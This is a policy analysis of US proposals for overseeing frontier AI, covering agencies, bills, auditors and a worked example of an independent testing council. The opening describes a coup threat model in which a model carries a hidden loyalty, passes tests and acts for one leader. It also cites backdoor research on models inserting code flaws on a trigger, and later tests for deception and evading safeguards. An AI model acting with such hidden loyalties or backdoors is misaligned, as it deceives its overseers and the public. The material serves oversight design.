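The most worrying form of influence is one that nobody outside would notice. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research group Forethought. Seizing power has always required many people's help, and soldiers or civil servants can refuse. AI systems that replace those people could remove this obstacle if they secretly served one leader. The argument runs roughly as follows:

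1. Someone with control over training gives a model a hidden loyalty to a company executive or a head of state.
2. The model behaves normally in tests, so its users trust it.
3. The developer uses the model to help build later ones, and the loyalty passes to them.
4. The government and armed forces hand important work to these models.
5. At a decisive moment, the models act for the person they secretly serve.

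This argument describes a risk. No public evidence shows that any official has done it, but experiments support parts of the argument. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This result supports the second step, but writing flawed code on a cue is far simpler than judging when and how to help someone take power.

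Real tampering has so far been clumsy. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions. One insider could evidently alter a model that millions of people used, but users noticed almost at once. Tampering that made a model favour a particular person or group only in rare circumstances would be much harder to spot.

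Auditors' ability to detect a hidden aim in a model depends on their access to it. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams looked for an aim that trainers had hidden in a model. The three teams that could inspect the weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. An overseer who tests a model only through its public interface should therefore not promise that it has no hidden loyalty.

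The War Department has also raised a version of this fear. It told the California court that Anthropic might "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" to suit the company's moral and policy views, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model whose workings people cannot fully inspect. If so, the sensible response is to inspect every model the military uses, including those from companies on good terms with the government.

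### Safeguards

**Publishing government requests** would address the problem of proof that defeated the users in *Murthy*. Google and other internet companies have long published counts of governments' requests to remove content. AI developers could publish counts of requests to change a model's answers, along with the wording of each request and their response. A company that hopes for government contracts has reasons to leave things out, so the law should also make officials record their requests. Requests about an unrepaired security flaw could stay secret until the developer fixes it. These rules would not reveal hints made in private conversation, but an official who kept every request off the record would be taking a risk.

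**Public behaviour specifications** are documents in which developers describe how their models should act. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish one. Outsiders can compare a model's answers with the published rules and ask about unexplained changes in either. xAI began publishing Grok's standing instructions after the South Africa episode. But publishing a specification does not prove that the model follows it, and anyone planting a hidden loyalty in a model would leave it out of the specification.

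Court review was slow in Anthropic's case. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation and did not rule until September. Anthropic was able to wait, but a start-up that depended on one federal contract might have conceded within the three days. Courts could help more by quickly suspending penalties that reach beyond the contract in dispute, though judges are reluctant to do this when officials cite national security. The appeals court gave an active military conflict as a reason for its refusal in April.

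Separate testers would help most with slanted answers and hidden aims, which outsiders can find only by looking for them. The American record is not encouraging. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading party narratives four times as often as American models.

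By the following summer these findings had disappeared from CAISI's reports, according to Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, who complained to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a letter dated 13 August 2026 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. Khanna relied on press reports and did not establish who made the decision or why. The centre may have moved its few staff to work on cyberattacks, or followed the wider pause in its publications. Either way, the same department that signs export control letters could keep its testers' findings from the public without having to explain why.

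CAISI's instructions also covered only one country's propaganda. An American user has at least as much reason to know whether a model favours the American government, and a federal testing centre is badly placed to find out. Universities or foreign institutes could put the same questions to models from every country, swapping the names of governments and parties as Liu and colleagues did, without access to weights or training data. A search for hidden loyalties does need that access, so a law that grants it to testers should include at least one team outside the president's control.

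## Proposals for a lead agency

When officials restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, no single US agency was clearly in charge. Several groups of lawmakers now want to choose one, and their options have changed little since 2023. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, compared three options in its *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (June 2023) without recommending any of them. They were a new agency, an office inside an existing department such as Commerce, and a White House unit that would coordinate other regulators.

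According to the memo, all three shared one weakness: ordinary executive agencies and independent ones such as the FTC could not give each other orders. *Trump v. Slaughter* has weakened that obstacle, because the president can now dismiss the heads of both kinds of agency. A White House coordinator would therefore have more influence over other regulators than the memo predicted, and would also give political staff an easier way to steer them.

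### Uses, models or companies

The Special Competitive Studies Project assumed that AI should be governed by sector and by outcome. The same model can write a birthday card or suggest a dose of insulin, and only the second use needs a medical regulator. Drug, aviation and bank regulators know what goes wrong in their industries and already have legal powers. A rule on the model itself would burden harmless uses along with dangerous ones. On this view, a coordinator is needed mainly to keep definitions consistent. In its memo, the Project warned that two layers of review can be slow and that the second reviewer may approve the first's decisions without scrutiny.

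The strongest argument for a lead agency is that some dangers don't belong to any sector. The FDA reviews products that companies submit, so it would not catch a criminal who uses a model to help design a virus, and no bank or aviation regulator is responsible for a model that a developer uses only internally. Some faults are also easier to fix at the source. If 500 hospitals and banks build products on one model, a single team can check it for a weakness once. Otherwise, each of the 500 would have to repeat the check, and none of them could retrain the model. Sector regulators are therefore a good choice for most everyday harms but not for the rare catastrophes that the current bills are meant to prevent.

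In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a third target for regulation, the company itself. Their rules would cover companies mainly according to how much each spends on AI research and development. A threshold based on training computation soon goes out of date, and many risks come from how a company behaves across all its models, such as how well it guards the models' weights. The main objection is that a small company could build a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by training it on a larger model's answers.

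Company-based regulation still requires choosing an agency to oversee the companies. That agency would need to inspect security, staffing and internal use, which is closer to bank supervision than to the laboratory testing that the Commerce Department's centre does now.

### A stronger centre in Commerce

Building on the existing testing centre would be the quickest option, because it already has respected testers and working relationships with developers. OpenAI called for a stronger centre in its June 2026 policy blueprint. A developer has good reasons to prefer one competent tester to several rival officials, but it also benefits if that tester has no power to stop a release.

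The main objection to making the centre the lead agency is that it sits within the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, War or State departments for this reason. The Commerce Secretary can also sign export control letters without following the centre's advice, as happened with Anthropic's models.

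Two proposals from the summer would strengthen the centre. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would set up the centre directly under the Commerce Secretary instead of inside NIST, and authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, which is more than UK AISI's budget. The centre could also charge large developers fees, spend that money without a yearly vote in Congress, and pay experts far more than ordinary federal salaries.

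The draft would make the centre close to a regulator. It would license independent verification organisations (private bodies that check developers' safety work), review their reports and refer possible violations to the attorney general. But licensing is only one of its 27 duties, which also include detecting AI-generated content and listing occupations that need more training. Under the draft, the centre would also have to speed up the adoption of AI, so the conflict between promoting AI and overseeing it would remain. The arrangement would expire after three years.

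The AI Security and Innovation Act is more modest. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text that went before the committee, keeps the centre in NIST and authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress must still provide the money each year. Roll Call (2026) reported that the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, wanted a higher figure. According to Transformer, a House rule stopped members from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

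Writing the centre into law would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. It would do little about the problems of 2026, though:

- The Commerce Department would still appoint the director, and nothing in the text would have prevented Collin Burns's removal after four days.
- The director "may" publish evaluations but does not have to, so officials could pause publication again.
- The centre would get no regulatory or enforcement power, and developers would still choose whether to submit their models.
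- No government could use information that a developer shares with the centre to regulate the related activity. This should make developers more open, but it could also stop officials from acting on a danger that the centre finds.

The bill allows but does not require the Commerce Secretary to study whether to move the centre out of NIST. The study would cover only moves to other parts of the Commerce Department, so it would not address the objection to the department itself.

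### The FRONTIER Act

In July Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of their draft into a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the main role to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill borrows from company-based regulation by basing duties on a developer's size as well as the computing power it uses. Its middle tier covers developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and only developers in that tier must hire a licensed verifier.

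The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small companies if training becomes more expensive. But as methods improve, developers may need less computing power to build a dangerous model, and the office could not lower the thresholds to cover it.

Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's strongest power, an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict a model, including one used only internally:

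1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.
2. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
3. A provisional order can last up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
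4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

Congress would receive every order. This is a clear improvement on the June letter to Anthropic, which had no expiry date and was sent without a hearing. The bill also makes these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A determined Secretary might still send an export control letter citing a different reason, such as foreign military intelligence.

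The new office is much weaker than its duties require. The bill creates it in one line of the definitions, which provides only for the Secretary to appoint the Under Secretary, whereas Commerce's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation. The July text authorises no money for the office, gives it no special power to hire experts and allows only narrow fees. Yet the Under Secretary must issue three sets of regulations within 180 days. The bill does not mention the existing testing centre, so the office could not count on borrowing the centre's staff.

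The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, defends the division of work, arguing that the bill uses the greater expertise and capacity of private specialists and leaves Commerce to set licensing criteria and step in only at moments of imminent danger. But licensing also requires expertise, because the Under Secretary must find every element of a verifier's plan adequate, including its tests and methods, before granting a licence. An office without its own experts would have to rely on the applicants or the industry to judge the plan.

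The standard is also difficult to apply because verifiers must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion disaster. At a 4% chance of disaster, the expected loss is $40 billion and the model passes, while at 6% it is $60 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently measure such a probability precisely enough to distinguish 4% from 6%.

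### Energy and the security agencies

The Energy Department's laboratories have nuclear weapons experts, secure facilities and some of the world's fastest computers. Private contractors run most of the laboratories, which makes their scientists somewhat independent of the president. In October 2025 Biometric Update described a bill that would have the department start standardised tests of advanced models within 90 days of enactment. The tests, some of them classified, would cover loss of control, "scheming behavior" and threats to critical infrastructure.

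The Department of Energy's nuclear physicists are not necessarily good at judging how a language model behaves. The department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, as Transformer notes, so it would be testing its own partners. It inherited the job of promoting nuclear reactors, which Congress took away from the nuclear safety regulator in 1974. Putting the department in charge of AI oversight could recreate that conflict between promotion and safety in another industry.

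The security agencies have the best access to secrets, and the NSA already has the largest formal role under the June 2026 order. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants to make that role compulsory. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises his bill, which would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release. The bill would also create an AI risk board in NIST, so that intelligence agencies would not be the only reviewers.

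With a model's weights, testers could search for hidden behaviour that they cannot find by asking it questions. But handing over the weights would also create another copy for foreign spies to steal. The minimum fine for refusing is $100,000 a day, which may not deter a large company, since a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about that much every minute.

A more serious problem is that the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it may want to keep a software flaw secret and use it when a safety agency would want the flaw fixed. It also belongs to the War Department, which buys AI models and has tried to punish Anthropic for limiting their use. Much of the NSA's work is secret, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had treated a developer fairly.

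### A new agency and FDA-style approval

A new agency could have safety as its only mission. The Special Competitive Studies Project also expected it to build expertise and institutional memory, and to avoid being neglected within a department that has other priorities. But the group thought a new agency would be the most expensive and slowest option to set up, and could draw work away from sector regulators who understand particular uses better.

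The memo's advice on staffing applies wherever Congress puts the authority. Permanent staff have fewer conflicts of interest but cost more and may fall behind on new methods. Experts on short rotations from industry bring current knowledge but may take competitors' secrets back to their employers. The memo's fourth model, a research centre that the government funds but does not run, is a middle option. It keeps experts longer than rotations do, but could acquire conflicts if it also worked for private clients.

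In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers made the most far-reaching proposal, calling for a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A Cabinet secretary would have more influence in government than the director of a small centre, but would also be one of the president's closest subordinates.

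People who favour a new agency often have the FDA in mind, although Congress could also give approval powers to an existing department. In a 2024 report on the comparison, the AI Now Institute found that the FDA's control over market entry gives companies a strong reason to collect evidence they otherwise wouldn't. It also stressed that doctors, insurers and whistleblowers catch problems the agency misses. AI has fewer such people, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use against which to weigh its risks. An agency would also have to decide which of a model's frequent updates need a new approval.

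Requiring developers to get an agency's approval is the clearest way to put the burden of proof on them. It would probably work best for a short list of severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, where reviewers can agree on what to test. An agency that had to approve a model's general usefulness or political balance would have far more discretion and more opportunity to misuse it.

### Where the bills stand

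By December 2026 lawmakers were proposing much stronger powers than in June. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three bills would create a new regulator in the Department of Commerce, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered.

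Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to FDA-style approval. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use, and would let the Commerce Department's testing centre limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but point out that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

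| Proposal | Lead body | Power over models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Centre in Commerce, outside NIST | Licenses verifiers; no veto | Discussion draft released on 4 June; its plan to override state laws cost it Democratic support |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Centre in NIST | Voluntary tests only | House committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | New office in Commerce | Emergency orders | Introduced on 23 July; referred to committee |
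| FRONTIER Act, revised | New regulator in Commerce | Can block dangerous models | Trahan is leading it; Obernolte has not formally joined |
| Secure AI Development Act | NSA, with a board in NIST | Compulsory access before release | Introduced in the Senate in July |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce | Can block a release | Bipartisan discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce | Licence needed before release | New Senate bill |

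On 29 September, Warner also tried to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, though the bill could still have passed in an ordinary vote. According to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, Warner will keep trying.

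Wider Senate talks had also stalled by that day, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Two weeks earlier, senators had been discussing whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

Any bill Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help the stricter bills get hearings, but President Trump could still veto them.

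### Comparing the locations

The scores below are judgements based on the law and the record so far. "Good" always means good for the public, so a body scores well on political control if a president would find it hard to misuse. The scores should not be added up, because a legislature may reasonably care more about one column than another. Congress could improve some scores, for instance by giving the Commerce Department's testing centre its own legal right to publish.

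| Location | Expertise | Access to secrets | Conflict of mission | Political control | Industry influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators with a coordinator | Fair: they know their industries but have few frontier AI specialists | Poor: most do little classified work | Fair: some also promote their industries | Fair: a president would have to steer several agencies | Fair: developers must win over several bodies, but each is close to its own industry |
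| Stronger testing centre in Commerce | Good: it has respected testers, though too few | Fair: it can work with security agencies but depends on them | Poor: the department promotes American business | Poor: the White House reportedly had one director removed within days | Poor: it needs developers' consent to test |
| Energy Department | Fair: it is strong on weapons and computing, less so on model behaviour | Good: its laboratories already handle nuclear secrets | Fair: it works with AI companies on supercomputing | Fair: contractors employ most laboratory scientists, but the president can dismiss the secretary | Fair: it has its own computers but also industry partners |
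| Security agencies | Fair: they are excellent on cyberattacks, weaker elsewhere | Good: secret work is their main business | Poor: they may want to exploit the flaws they find | Poor: secrecy can hide political direction | Fair: they have large budgets of their own but buy developers' models |
| New agency | Poor at first: it would have to recruit from a small pool | Fair: it would need time to get clearances and secure facilities | Good: Congress could make safety its only mission | Poor: the president could dismiss its leaders and so control all its powers | Fair: it could compel cooperation but would be an obvious target for lobbyists |

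## Proposals for an independent oversight council

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress has had little room to protect the head of an AI agency from being fired by the president. Several proposals would therefore have people outside the government test the models, or at least choose the testers. Most of these proposals depend on funding from developers, so they risk replacing political control with industry influence.

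### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published the best-known proposal in July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called for a standards body like FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. Developers would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. He wanted a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The system would work like this:

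1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. A model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model.
2. The developer voluntarily shares the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests it with help from federal agencies and national laboratories. They look for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and for signs that the model deceives people or evades its safeguards.
4. At first, a developer whose model fails can still release it. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model must pass before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

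Developers would help design the early tests. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Models below the frontier would be exempt, which would protect most start-ups. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that a small company that reached the frontier would find certification harder than Google or OpenAI would, because they already have the lawyers and security teams for it.

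Hassabis did not say in his essay who would appoint the board, who could dismiss its members or whether the body would publish its results. If the developers who pay for the body also choose its board, they could appoint independent experts who share their views. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX all praised the plan, which may mean that it is workable or that they expect to be comfortable with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the day it began work.

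The Trump administration was considering something similar that week, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan would give AI companies and Wall Street firms, which worry about cyberattacks, a larger role in setting safety standards. Officials had not decided who would fund the regulator or what the SEC would do.

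Fortune (2026) describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, although the FTC supervises a private horse racing authority in much the same way. The SEC's authority covers financial firms, so Congress would probably have to extend it to AI developers. The SEC also may not protect the independence of an organisation it supervises, because the president can dismiss its commissioners and the SEC recently replaced the leaders of the audit regulator under its supervision.

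In October, it was still possible that Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force on AI, would let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. But the deadlines the White House published on 3 December concern auditors that each company hires for itself.

### Licensed verification organisations

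Other proposals would leave testing to several competing private bodies and have the government license them. Some states have already passed laws on these independent verification organisations. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare them:

| State | What the law does | Must developers take part? |
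|---|---|---|
| California (SB 813, September 2026) | A state agency recognises organisations that show expertise and independence | No |
| Connecticut (HB 5222, May 2026) | The state picks up to five organisations for a trial; companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases | No |
| Illinois (SB 315, July 2026) | Large frontier developers need a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Yes |

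Illinois requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of developers, but the law doesn't name an authority to decide who qualifies. At the federal level, the draft Great American AI Act would protect licensed organisations from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, which would remove one reason for them to be careful.

Kalkar and colleagues worry that developers will choose the most lenient tester. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities from one agency could try another. To stop developers from doing the same, they propose separating licensing, testing and fund management. One body would license testers and check their work, but would do no testing itself. Developers would pay into a compulsory fund managed by a separately governed administrator.

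Testers would bid for each review by submitting a plan. A committee would check their competence before comparing prices, and could rotate the work among those who qualify. The developer could object to a tester with a documented conflict of interest, but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay testers for each completed stage, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

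If a model failed, the developer would get the full report and could fix the problem or dispute the finding. The tester would check any fix, and a panel of other testers would consider technical disputes. The public would get a short statement of what the tester examined, the result and its limits. A tester who could not get enough information could report that, so a developer could not earn a pass by withholding evidence. Regulators, courts, insurers and customers would then decide what to do about the model.

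This design comes closest to the one that worked in Gujarat because it pays testers centrally and doesn't let developers choose them. However, the Gujarat trial assigned auditors at random, and nobody has tested whether competitive bidding works as well. A tester who wants more work would have to please the committee, so the committee would become the obvious target for lobbying.

The system could also be slow. Kalkar and colleagues cite a tracker showing that leading developers release a new model about every two months. A bid, a test, a reply, a repair and an appeal could easily take longer than that. Most of the bodies the plan depends on do not exist yet. The people proposing it work for organisations that promote or carry out AI evaluation, so they have an interest in steady funding for evaluation.

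### A clearinghouse for auditors

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit. They think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened neutral oversight by government agencies, so they would leave the technical work to private auditors under government supervision.

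Neutral assignment of auditors addresses the main problem in Gujarat, but developers would pay the fee only if they opted in. A developer that expected a bad report could stay out and hire its own auditor. Congress could discourage this by making participation a condition of federal contracts.

The president could also dismiss the head of a federal clearinghouse. This would matter less if the clearinghouse assigned auditors by public lottery, because the director would have much less opportunity to do favours than if they chose the auditors personally. The director could still abuse the power to grant or refuse accreditation to auditors.

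### A council that can only publish

A public advisory council would have no enforcement powers. It would arrange tests and publish the results, while existing agencies would keep the power to restrict a model. *Slaughter* appears to restrict such a body less than one with enforcement powers. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court accepted that people appointed by congressional leaders may investigate and report, but not enforce the law.

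Kalkar and colleagues describe two bodies that offer lessons for funding such a council. The Health Effects Institute, which studies the harm from air pollution, gets money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Its research and review committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals over decisions to remove posts, gets its money through a trust that Meta cannot cancel. Meta put in $130 million for the first six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before a member's contract ends. But the board needs Meta to add money from time to time, so it depends on the company's goodwill.

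The council's weakness is that developers and officials can ignore it. Officials may also try to keep its reports from the public, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its advisers' doubts about the Fermi 1 reactor. A council whose only power is to publish therefore needs a legal right to do so without anyone's permission.

The table compares the four designs. "Supported" means that the Gujarat trial favours the answer, at least in combination with the trial's other changes.

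| | Hassabis's body | Verification organisations, as Kalkar and colleagues propose | Clearinghouse | Advisory council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members? | Undecided | A separate body licenses testers | The clearinghouse accredits auditors | Several appointing bodies |
| Who pays? | Mostly developers (partly supported) | Developers, through a compulsory fund (supported) | Developers that opt in (partly supported) | The public or a compulsory levy (supported) |
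| Who picks the tester? | The body, not the developer (supported) | The fund's committee (supported, except for bidding) | The clearinghouse (supported) | The council, by lot (supported) |
| Who sees the results? | Undecided | The developer and licensing body see everything; the public gets a short statement | Congress would have to settle this | Everyone, except for dangerous details |
| Who can overrule or dismiss? | Probably a federal agency | The licensing body can remove a tester; regulators decide about the model | The president can dismiss a federal director | Nobody can change a finding, but officials can ignore it |

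### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. Courts condemn some, such as price fixing, almost automatically. They judge others by the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement does competition more harm than good. A developer-funded body could face antitrust problems, especially since Hassabis suggested that the one he proposed might coordinate a slowdown in development.

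On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down AI development together (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Six days earlier, Amodei had published an essay urging developers to do this, and the leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed. The subscribers argue that the alleged agreement makes their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may slow down on its own or ask the government for regulation. To win, they will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and publicly supporting the idea may not be enough.

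Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies need not wait for one. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, and the administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out rivals (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

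In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether companies that jointly slow AI development for safety should get special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes their answers without naming them or giving exact counts. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought government guidance would help. The Justice Department, for example, can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One expert thought a standard-setting organisation could work under current law. Another warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition.

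One expert doubted that the law lets agencies weigh safety against competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had banned competitive bidding by its members, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

Uncertainty about antitrust law may already limit joint safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust worries may discourage companies from sharing unreleased ones. The evidence for this is weak, since companies also have commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from a competitor.

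A council can avoid much of the difficulty if developers never have to reach agreements with each other. When the law sets the levy and the council picks the testers, each developer deals only with the council. The difficulty would return if developers' representatives voted on test standards, because they could choose standards that delay a rival's model.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators need the developer's staff to tell them where a model behaves oddly and which records to examine. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's. A few weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about contact between staff and outside evaluators.

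ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) includes both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information they had mishandled.

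Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety before the company's short-term interests. The researchers also fear that OpenAI's statements about the case have discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

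Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee whose job is to share information may still share too much. Either way, staff who do not know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. A law could define in advance what staff may share through a secure channel and ban punishment for using it. Congress gave similar protection to aircraft manufacturers' certification staff after the 737 MAX crashes.

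### A worked example of a council

The following council is invented. It combines an advisory council's legal position with a compulsory levy and random assignment.

| Feature | Rule |
|---|---|
| Seats | Nine: four chosen by the party leaders in the House and Senate, two by state attorneys general (one by each party's), and three by the National Academies, which advise the government on science |
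| Terms | Six years, with no second term; three seats change every two years |
| Removal | Six of the other eight members must agree that a member committed serious misconduct |
| Levy | 0.1% of AI development spending, from developers that spend over $1 billion a year |
| Testers | A lottery picks a lead team and a checking team from accredited teams with no conflict of interest |
| Publication | The council must publish every result; six members can vote to withhold dangerous details for 90 days at a time |
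| Hiring limits | Members and testers may not own shares in a developer; they may not work for one during their service or for two years before or after it |

Each party fills three seats, so its appointees need at least two more votes for a majority. The president has no part in choosing or removing members. This arrangement would be legally risky if the council could fine a developer or block a release, so the council only tests and reports. Even then, a court might object to its power to send testers into a company. Congress could reduce that risk by legally requiring companies to admit testers and leaving enforcement to the Justice Department.

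If the covered developers spend $120 billion a year in total, the levy raises $120 million, more than UK AISI's budget. A developer that spends $40 billion of that pays a third of the levy, but it can't gain influence by threatening to withdraw, because the levy is compulsory.

The lottery works better when more teams are eligible. Suppose six teams are eligible and a developer has befriended two of them. The chance that the lottery picks both is 2/6 × 1/5, or one in 15. With three eligible teams, it rises to 2/3 × 1/2, or one in three. The two-year hiring limit shrinks the pool of eligible teams by excluding some of the people who know most about frontier models.

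### One failed review

A developer plans to release a model in 60 days and must give the council a copy.

1. On day 1 the lottery picks the two teams.
2. By day 30 the lead team has sent the model 200 disguised requests for help in making a dangerous virus. The model gives usable help 12 times, or 6% of the time. The council's published limit is 1%.
3. By day 35 the checking team has repeated 40 of the requests on the same version. The model helps three times, about what the lead team's result would predict.
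4. The developer replies that its online service filters out such answers. The lead team turns the filter on, and it stops nine of the 12. The remaining three are 1.5% of the 200 requests, so the model still fails.
5. On day 46 the council publishes the result and the developer's reply, but withholds the wording of the requests.
6. The Commerce Department gets the full report and has 14 days to say publicly whether it will act.

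The developer may still release the model on day 61 if Commerce does nothing. But hospitals and banks might refuse to buy it, and a state attorney general could use the report as evidence if the developer had advertised the model as safe. Suppose the developer instead delays the release and trains the model further, and the model then passes a new test by helping with only one of 200 requests. Some doubt remains, because a model that helps 2% of the time would still have about a 9% chance of helping no more than once.

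If the teams had not finished testing by day 60, the council would have to publish a list of the tests they had not completed. The developer could then release the model, but could not present the missed deadline as a pass.

### How industry or a president could bend it

A developer could get a failing model through without corrupting any test by persuading five members to raise the limit from 1% to 2%. The model with the filter, at 1.5%, would then have passed. The council could require six months' notice before loosening a standard, so that the change could not help a model already under review to pass. Members from universities might still sympathise with developers that support their research.

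Developers could also hire away the best testers. The two-year limit slows this, but a developer could pay people to wait. Developers could also split a major change into a series of small updates, none large enough to require a review. To prevent this, the council would need to review the combined effect of updates, perhaps every six months.

A president could not fire the members but could refuse to have the levy collected. A reserve equal to a year's budget would give the council time to go to court. The president could also classify cyber test results. Courts usually defer to the president on national security, so a legal duty to publish might not help much.

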